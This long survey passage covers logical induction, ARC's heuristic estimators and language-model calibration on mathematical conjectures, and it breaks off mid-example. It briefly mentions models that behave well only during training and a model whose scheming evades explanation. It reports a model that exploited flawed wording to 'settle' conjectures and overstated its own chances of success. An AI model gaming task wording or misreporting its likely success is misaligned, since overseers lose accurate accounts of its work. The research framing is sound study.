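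*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a numerical guarantee, but for a predictor that nobody can build. The paper takes up Kosoy's question of how to learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence of bits. Its predictor weighs hypotheses by their simplicity, as Solomonoff's does, and consults a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox.

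Suppose a rule sets upper and lower limits on the probability that the next bit is a 1. Kusum proved that the expected number of times the predictor misses those limits by more than ε is at most

(K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 1,000, the predictor will miss by more than ten percentage points at most about 35,000 times on average. Simpler rules have lower limits, which is the kind of result Kosoy had hoped for when she proposed putting simple traders first.

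Kusum also compared the predictor's calibration with a logical inductor's. If the predictor makes infinitely many forecasts near 80%, the frequency of 1s among them must settle close to 80%, while for a logical inductor the frequency is guaranteed only to keep returning close to 80%. The comparison slightly favors the predictor, because it sees each bit before forecasting the next, and a stronger theorem covers logical inductors that get regular feedback. Kusum's theorem shows that learning partial rules is compatible with a finite bound on mistakes, but it doesn't help establish such a bound for mathematics, where proofs don't arrive on a regular schedule.

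### Mathematicians and philosophers in 2026

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, the mathematician Levine (2026) presented logical induction as an established tool. It appears in a discussion of programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A surprising theorem of logic implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate. But FairBot relies on finding a proof, and a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine offered logical induction as "one answer", since a logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent will cooperate". Levine ended the discussion with an open problem about how long the proofs have to be, and did not ask anyone to make logical inductors fast enough for the programs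 to use.

Some philosophers were still looking for a method of this kind. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) started from two demands Hilary Putnam had made of any logic of scientific reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, which ideally means a program can compute them. They proved that these demands conflict if the language includes arithmetic and the probabilities must respect everything Peano arithmetic proves.

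Their proof is close to Alex's 2017 argument. One could use such a program to compute a list that settles every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. At best, a program can approach a coherent set of probabilities in the limit, with no indication at any stage of how close it is. Mercier and colleagues thought this useless in practice, since for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile." They pointed out that statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but usually know how fast their methods converge.

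They concluded that they were "still unsure" how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggested looking for a middle ground, perhaps by requiring only that someone who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B. They did not mention logical induction, although it is an obvious candidate, since its daily prices are computable but not exactly coherent on any given day. One paper is weak evidence about a whole discipline, but they specialize in computable probability and were writing about logical omniscience almost ten years after the result. If they had considered logical induction, they would probably have raised the same objection that Rob and Alex raised in 2017.

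## Estimates from heuristic arguments, a second formal approach, 2022–2026

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it, but a logical inductor has no direct way to use those reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a different sort of program, which they called a heuristic estimator. It would take explicit but non-rigorous arguments about a quantity, return a best estimate, and revise that estimate as more arguments arrived. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's work in 2016.

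### Counting twin primes

How many twin prime pairs, such as 11 and 13, are there below one million? A number near t has a chance of about 1/ln t of being prime, or one in 14 near a million. It is extraordinarily hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. The presumption of independence is the rule that if you know nothing about how two events are related, you multiply their probabilities. This makes the chance of a pair near t about 1/(ln t)². Adding up these chances gives

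∫ dt/(ln t)², from 2 to 1,000,000, ≈ 6,250 pairs

The two events are related, and anyone who notices how can revise the estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. They are both odd half the time, because if one is odd, so is the other. This doubles the estimate to about 12,500. If they were independent, neither would be divisible by 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. The actual fraction is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Multiplying by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4 reduces the estimate to about 9,370. The same correction is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The corrections for all primes together multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,248 pairs.

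The true count is 8,169, so the revised estimate is about 1% too high. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that the formula's percentage error approaches zero as the range grows. PrimePages' *Twin Primes* compares the formula with the count below ten billion, where the error is less than 0.005%, and Dubner's *Twin Prime Statistics* (2005) gives statistics that support it up to 10^600. The formula still assumes that no further relation between x and x + 2 matters. If someone found one that did, the estimate would have to change again.

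The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so applying the presumption again gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. But the uncorrected calculation also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1. One of those two numbers is always even, so the only prime pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and his co-authors concluded that these probabilities account for bad luck but not for an overlooked relation.

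They gave a subtler example from Fermat's last theorem. For cubes, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions to a³ + b³ = c³, with about three among numbers up to a million. There are none, which had about a 5% chance of happening by luck. However, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution arises from smaller ones this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The same method predicts rare solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler had conjectured that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

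Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

### The conditions and the open problem

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. A probability is the special case in which Y is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The 2022 paper lists six conditions:

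- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X does not change the estimate of X.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

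The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" precisely.

Even linearity rules out some natural estimators, such as one that always returns the midpoint of the range that proofs allow. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. This estimator gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2. A sensible estimator would give each of them ¼.

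Christiano and colleagues did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because some make it less accurate. In the twin prime count, for example, taking into account that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even moves the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, further from the truth. Someone who chose which arguments to present could therefore bias the estimate.

They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their main open problem is to find one that also accepts the informal arguments mathematicians find convincing and rejects spurious ones. For the twin primes, some formal version of the Hardy–Littlewood argument should keep the estimate close to 8,248 whatever other arguments anyone adds, including ones chosen to mislead. A program could pass any fixed list of such tests by having the answers built in, so they planned to keep a private set of examples.

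A simpler version of the problem is to estimate how often a circuit built from gates such as AND and OR outputs 1 on random input bits. The simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one small example, the last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two AND gates does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the method gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The right answer is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and usually agree.

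The paper's best candidate, cumulant propagation, uses arguments to choose which correlations to track. Cumulants include averages, covariances, and statistics that relate three or more quantities. The method sets any cumulant it isn't tracking to zero, which is its form of the presumption of independence. It often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

For example, suppose three events each have probability 1/3 and no two can occur together. The covariance of each pair is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. If the estimator is given these covariances but sets the three-way cumulant to zero, its estimate of the probability that all three events occur is 1/27 − 3 × (1/3 × 1/9) = −2/27, or about −7%. Each step follows the rule, but the result violates the condition about proofs, because a probability is provably at least 0.

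### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further condition that might narrow the search, and argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Ideal Bayesian reasoners have this property, because if they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they would already be more confident today.

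Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and the 4 for √102 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations the estimate is 78, which is exact. The estimator should be ready to move at each step, but it should not expect to move in a particular direction. Formally, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

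G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

They called this iterated estimation. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires that, by the estimator's own reckoning, its errors are uncorrelated with the estimates it has already made. This rules out exaggerated estimates, such as 7 where the true values average 6 and 2 where they average 3. The errors may average out to zero, but moving every estimate towards the middle would improve accuracy.

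Both properties are hard to use because they depend on the estimator's estimates of its own output. A program could detect questions about its own estimates and return whatever answer iterated estimation requires, without its other estimates being any more reasonable. Working out what a complicated program will estimate about itself is also difficult.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried comparing estimates with the true values, a test they called accuracy. Over a known collection of problems, the estimator's errors must average zero and, in stronger versions, be uncorrelated with certain predictors. This is easier to check, but achieving it can take too much computation. For the expected product of several correlated normal variables, they showed that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary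 logic puzzle. They suspected that no accurate estimator of any kind would be tractable. They could achieve approximate accuracy efficiently under certain assumptions about the predictors, but left the general case open. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality remain descriptions of an ideal estimator that nobody has built.

### How this differs from logical induction

A logical inductor learns from proved theorems, whereas a heuristic estimator takes as input arguments that somebody else has found, so its estimates are only as good as those arguments. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had predicted well. Christiano's group thought mathematicians had already seen such arguments predict well, and wanted to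 formalize the kind of reasoning that mathematicians had learned to trust.

LIA provably meets the logical induction criterion, but nobody has a program that meets the six conditions. Meeting them would not ensure good estimates either, because an estimator could satisfy them all and still be certain that a solution in cubes exists until someone pointed out the formula. Non-dogmatism keeps a logical inductor from ending up certain of a claim that the axioms leave open, while a heuristic estimator may assign a claim probability 1 immediately and lower it only when given a counterargument.

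The conditions apply to any finite set of arguments, so they offer guarantees at a finite time, without waiting for a market to learn. Given the short proof that the truth values of a claim and its negation add up to 1, an estimator would have to make their probabilities add up to 1 at once, whereas a logical inductor's prices only approach this. Iterated estimation is similarly an exact version of the logical inductor's eventual trust in its future prices. No one has yet found an estimator that meets the conditions, but one that did would escape much of Rob's 2017 complaint about guarantees in the limit.

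### Why ARC wants estimates for neural networks

ARC's researchers were more interested in neural networks than in number theory. They noted in 2022 that a network trained to predict the truth of mathematical statements might become a good heuristic estimator by itself. They wanted to understand what such a network learns.

Their practical concern is rare but disastrous behaviour. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on many inputs, which doesn't work if failures are too rare to turn up, or if the model behaves well only while it is being trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to measure the combined probability. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew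 they were independent could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

The 2025 post also set a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some estimator given a suitable explanation of the network can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation can be about as long as the network itself and need not make sense to people. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, the estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. Its method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally.

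Roughly, a mechanistic estimator doesn't extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network takes 20 input bits, so it has about a million possible inputs, and it outputs 0 or 1. A crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred randomly chosen inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would add only those hundred outputs and put it at about 0.0001, until it had an argument explaining why the other outputs should also be 1.

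This looks perverse, and sampling is clearly the better guide on the evidence given. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that such a run of 1s must have a cause in the network's structure, and that a good enough explanation would include it. The main doubt is whether this is always true. The probabilities are also informal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes them as the odds a smart gambler with limited computing power would give. Logical induction made a version of that idea precise, but ARC's estimators don't use it.

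### The results of 2025 and 2026

By November 2025 ARC had mechanistic methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The permanent is a sum of products that is very hard to compute exactly. ARC also had a proof sketch for random neural networks, which became a full result in May 2026.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and, in the usual version, replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random but known, and the task is to estimate the particular network's average output over random inputs.

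Finding a single unit's average output doesn't require sampling. If the unit replaces negative inputs with zero and its input follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is still roughly normal. Wu and colleagues propagate a description of these distributions from layer to layer, using cumulants to record how they depart from normal.

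This method is the cumulant propagation that failed as a general estimator in 2022, improved so that its errors shrink as the network gets wider. It works here because the cumulants it leaves out are small in a wide random network. For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², provided the number of layers is fixed and ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others.

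The theorem is again asymptotic, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that it guarantees nothing at any particular width. Unlike LIA, this algorithm is fast enough to test. Wu and colleagues found that, at a width of 256 and with the same amount of arithmetic, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The programs often take longer than sampling on real hardware because nobody has optimized them.

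The method did especially well on rare events. An event rarer than about one in 5,700 will probably not appear in 5,695 samples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. With about the same amount of arithmetic, the new method had a typical error of less than 30% on events a hundred times rarer. ARC wants estimates like this for catastrophes, though the events tested were only large outputs from random networks.

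Training a network can make the omitted cumulants important, so the method gives no good guarantees for the networks people use. ARC hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it and pass that record to the estimator as advice. Waiting until training is over might be too late, because a network's weights could in principle be as opaque as a thoroughly scrambled program. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

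In late 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. The June 2026 post said that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic could not see how a search for explanations could explain a model's scheming even if the scheming made no difference to its performance, without wasting effort on everything else that makes no difference. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

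Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thought very likely, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gave less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers at about 10%. If the plan was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within six to twelve months.

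## How well language models' confidence about mathematics matches results, 2022–2026

Nobody has yet built a general heuristic estimator, but anyone can ask a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, how sure it is of a mathematical answer. The number it gives is learned confidence, a probability that a trained model states or implies because of its training rather than a formal rule. A logical inductor comes with theorems about its prices, but researchers have mostly had to test a language model's confidence by collecting many answers given at a certain level, such as 80%, and counting how many are right.

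### Where the number comes from

Suppose you ask a model to multiply 17 by 23. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "391" a probability of 92%, you can take that as its confidence. You can also ask it to state its confidence next to the answer, and it might write 95%. Or you can ask the same question fifty times, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If 35 of the fifty answers are 391, the agreement among samples is 70%.

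A model's token probabilities need not match the confidence it prints as a number. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the two as separate measurements and assumes that neither equals the probability one wants. Token probabilities depend on wording. In the paper's medical example, two equivalent prompts each give a total of 60% to "urgent review" and "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing, but one prompt splits it 45% and 15% and the other 20% and 40%. A printed number may partly reflect rounding or how the model follows instructions. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a number printed before the model has reasoned about a problem can't draw on that reasoning.

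### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict text. At each step the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty discourages some kinds of miscalibration. Suppose that on a large group of questions the model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we score only whether the top answer is right or wrong, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673.

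Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved that a model's confidence in its most probable answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They then argued that training should already have made every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. An adjustment is easy, roughly, if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers to the question will be distributed. The claim that training makes these adjustments is an assumption with only partial theoretical support.

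The argument resembles the ones about traders, who would profit from a market that made the same mistake. In a language model, an easily learned adjustment takes the trader's place. The main difference is that a trader collects when the deductive process proves a claim, whereas the first stage of training scores a model against what people wrote. That text usually contains the right answer to a settled question, but it contains only opinions about an open conjecture, so the model learns to predict what mathematicians say about it, whether or not they are right.

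In a later stage of training, developers use a program to check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. This is closer to a deductive process, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. But in its simplest form, the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a model that is right 60% of the time earns the same reward whether it claims to be 60% or 99% sure. By contrast, a trader who paid 99 cents each for shares worth 60 cents on average would lose an average of 39 cents per share.

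Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account in more than 650 experiments on models of many sizes. They asked each question fifty times and measured agreement among the answers. Two of their four question sets were mathematical: GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and a set of mainly competition-level problems. Models trained only to predict text, even small ones, were well calibrated on both when they answered at once. When the same models reasoned step by step, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was then almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the answers agreed on it. When models with further training reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

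Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that reasoning could make models poorly calibrated, because a model cannot predict an answer it has yet to work out. Logical uncertainty arises in the same situation. Their theory is the best available explanation of why learned confidence is sometimes calibrated, but it does not cover the questions that need the most reasoning.

### Three measures of a forecast

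Researchers compute the calibration error by sorting a model's answers into bands by confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. In each band, they measure the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of correct answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

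AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration error can rank two models in the opposite order from AUROC and Brier score. Suppose two models each solve six problems out of ten. The first reports 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for solved and unsolved problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case. The second model reports 90% confidence on the six problems it solves and 50% on the four it doesn't. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.26, but its AUROC is 1, and its Brier score of 0.106 is better than the first model's 0.24.

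### Questions with known answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the larger models they tested at Anthropic were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which worked well on many tasks. In addition, they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing any answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

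In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two papers as showing that models can express calibrated confidence when asked in the right way.

Their own benchmark tested the printed confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Fifty of these are calculations, such as taking the third decimal digit of √867, multiplying it by √456 and rounding to the nearest whole number. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the whole benchmark, including questions nobody could answer without having been in a particular place, the best two models had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.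 Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time.

Easy mathematics is a weak test of calibration, because a model that is nearly always right can be well calibrated by giving 99% confidence for every answer. *DirEAG* (2026), which proposes a way to correct the confidence that models write in their output, left out the newest models because they might make too few errors on standard arithmetic problems to study.

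In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on an easier set of questions, GSM8K, and a harder one, GSMHard. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of GSM8K right, and its calibration error was 0.17 when they measured confidence by the tokens of the final answer. On GSMHard it got only 35% right but its confidence stayed close to 100%, so the error rose to 0.62.

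This happens because the final answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning before it. If a model working out 17 × 23 has already written "340 + 41" instead of "340 + 51", it will give 381 a probability close to 1. Ma and colleagues got lower errors by combining the probabilities of all the tokens in the reasoning, since a few improbable steps may indicate a mistake. Asking the model whether its answer was true also helped, but on GSMHard errors stayed above 0.3 with both methods.

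These errors are easy to correct with enough known results. If answers given at 97% confidence are right 35% of the time, one can read 97% as 35%. Such a correction reduced the error from 0.62 to 0.06, and as few as 50 examples were often enough. But the corrections did not always work on a different dataset or model. One fitted to Llama on GSMHard raised Llama's calibration error on GSM8K by 0.19, and one fitted to a different model on GSM8K raised Llama's error there by 0.46. Correcting a model's confidence about open conjectures would therefore require a set of similar conjectures with known outcomes.

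Training that rewards models for answers checked as correct has had mixed effects on calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that after such training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 21% to 36%, and its calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.35. The error also fell on three of four smaller sets and rose slightly on the fourth. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on MATH stayed at about 70%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because the model got better at mathematics, though the gap remained large.

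Larger models can be poorly calibrated too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found that almost all of them were worst calibrated when their confidence was high or very high. Exceptions included Claude 4.5 Opus, whose calibration error at the highest confidence level was only 0.05. The paper concludes that size and skill alone don't produce good calibration, which very likely requires training aimed at confidence. This is consistent with what is known about the rewards used in training, although outsiders can't see how the better-calibrated models were trained.

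### One hundred open conjectures

All these questions had known answers. In 2026, as AI systems were starting to settle well-known open problems, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence on research problems. They chose geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes, because some of the team had the expertise to judge the solutions.

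On 12 August the model listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, with a forecast for each from 50% to 99%. The researchers asked for fifty obscure problems and fifty that specialists would probably recognize, so that it wouldn't pick only easy targets. Models of the same family worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, computer algebra and several copies in parallel. A separate copy checked every claimed solution. The solutions also exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, though some of them assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

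Thirteen problems did not count. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions while compiling the list, and other people had published the other six. Three entries did not state a clear true-or-false question. In the last two cases, the model exploited mistakes in the wording. One of these conjectures was about an equation with a parameter a. When a = 0, the equation imposes no condition, so a simple function is a counterexample. This refutes the conjecture as worded on the list, but not the intended one.

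The forecasts for the remaining 87 problems averaged 61.7%, so a calibrated model would have solved about 54 of them. ChatGPT solved nine, or 10.3%. Someone else solved three more after the forecast date, but these count as failures because the forecasts were about the model's own success.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
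| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% every time. A 50% forecast misses by 0.5 whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and the Brier score squares the miss. A forecast of 62% scores 0.14 after a success but 0.38 after a failure, and there were 78 failures. Saying 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

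The forecasts were better at ranking the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues concluded that the forecasts could help a mathematician decide which problems to give the model, even though they were useless as literal probabilities.

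I would trust the overconfidence much more than the ranking.

Five of the nine successes came from two arguments, one of which settled two linked problems and the other three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links by resampling related problems in groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also did not specify how much effort each problem received. If the model worked harder on problems it had rated highly, that alone could have produced some of the association between its ratings and its successes.

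Neither objection explains why the model had nine successes when 54 were expected. The model's choice of problems doesn't explain the gap, because a calibrated forecaster can discard every problem it rates below 50% and still be right about 60% of the time when it gives a 60% chance. But the choice does limit what the result covers, since nobody knows how the model would have rated problems it considered hopeless or problems that somebody else picked.

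When the model failed, it had often mistaken a promising reduction for a nearly finished proof. For example, it estimated an 85% chance that it could prove a certain surface has index four, which means roughly that there are four independent ways to deform the surface that reduce its area. It reduced the claim to the signs of two explicit quantities and got no further. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) report something similar about other GPT models in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. Those models' failed attempts typically contained five to eight smaller results with proofs and read as though a solution was close, but neither the length of an attempt nor the number of results in it predicted success on the next try.

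Jenne and colleagues drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, so the models did not choose their own test. A GPT model rated how feasible each conjecture looked. The ratings averaged 0.34 for conjectures that the solving models went on to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved, with a lot of overlap. This is weak evidence that the model could rank conjectures by how likely they were to be proved, and only other copies of the models checked the proofs.

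A forecast of success also depends on the budget. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, found that language models could settle 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 30%, at up to $50 an attempt. With $200 an attempt, the best model settled 44% of a random sample of 100. ChatGPT's forecasts were for one or two sessions, but the work lasted almost three weeks, so the extra time should have made the forecast results easier to achieve.

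Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, and others may be less overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which is not about mathematics, tested a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find.

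### Success is not truth

ChatGPT estimated the probability that it would prove or disprove a conjecture, not the probability that the conjecture was true. One of the nine problems it solved was a proposed bound on a family of surfaces. It had given itself a 55% chance of settling the problem, and the attempt counts as a success because it disproved the conjecture by constructing surfaces that violate every bound of the proposed form. Conversely, a mathematician in 1990 could have been 95% sure that Fermat's last theorem was true while giving herself almost no chance of proving it.

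Logical induction and heuristic estimators concern the probability that a statement is true. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had language models rate the truth of unproved statements that someone later settled.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which a model without internet access receives a claim and a request to try to prove it. Since August 2026, the test has used claims that a recent paper refuted, such as disproved conjectures. One such claim is that some finite non-abelian group of odd order has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17, meaning that two randomly chosen elements give the same product in either order one time in 17. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of 168 responses to the August claims. It called the claim false in 77 responses and wrote that it could not prove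 it in the other 91.

This restraint is impressive, and the best open models did worse than a model that always declined to answer would have. But the test scores behaviour, not probabilities, and every claim in it is false. A model that disbelieved every conjecture would get full marks, so the results can't show whether a model's 70% confidence is too high or too low.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, each with a formal version of the original question. A proper test could ask a model trained before the solutions appeared how likely each statement was to be true, then compute the model's Brier score. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110, so a closely related model from the same developer may have already learned some answers. The wording of the statements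 could also distort the score, because a model that gave a sensible probability for the intended conjecture could score badly on the statement as written. In Jenne and colleagues' sample, models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, but many of the counterexamples seemed to exploit a missing assumption.

A test of this size would detect errors as large as ChatGPT's but not small ones. With 110 statements divided among ten bands of confidence, each band would have about eleven. At 50% confidence, chance alone would typically move a band's result by 15 percentage points. The test would also cover only conjectures settled within a year, which may be quite unlike those that stay open for a century.

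## Whether language models' probabilities fit together, 2022–2026

Researchers can't tell whether a model's confidence in conjectures is calibrated until mathematicians settle enough of them, but they can test the model's coherence right away. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and a 90% chance that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 6. The first claim implies the second, so it can't be more probable. If a share in a claim pays a dollar when the claim is true, a trader can sell a share in the first claim for 95 cents and buy one in the second for 90 cents. The trader keeps at least 5 cents even if nobody ever settles the claims, because if it owes a dollar on the first share, it also collects a dollar on the second.

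The economist Isaiah Andrews proposed testing and training language models this way in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The paper starts from Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a finite set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution agrees with all of them. So if a model avoids every Dutch book on a set of questions, its answers to those questions fully satisfy the laws of probability. Andrews stressed that the model could still have terrible judgement.

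### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

A tester doesn't have to guess which bets will exploit a model. A linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity within linear limits, can find the best ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave an example about a stock's return on the next trading day. They measured the return, z, in standard deviations of the stock's recent daily returns. A model gave these probabilities:

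- A, that z is at least −1 and below 0: 0.4000
- B, that z is at least 0 and below 1: 0.3833
- C, that z is at least −1 and below 1: 0.8167

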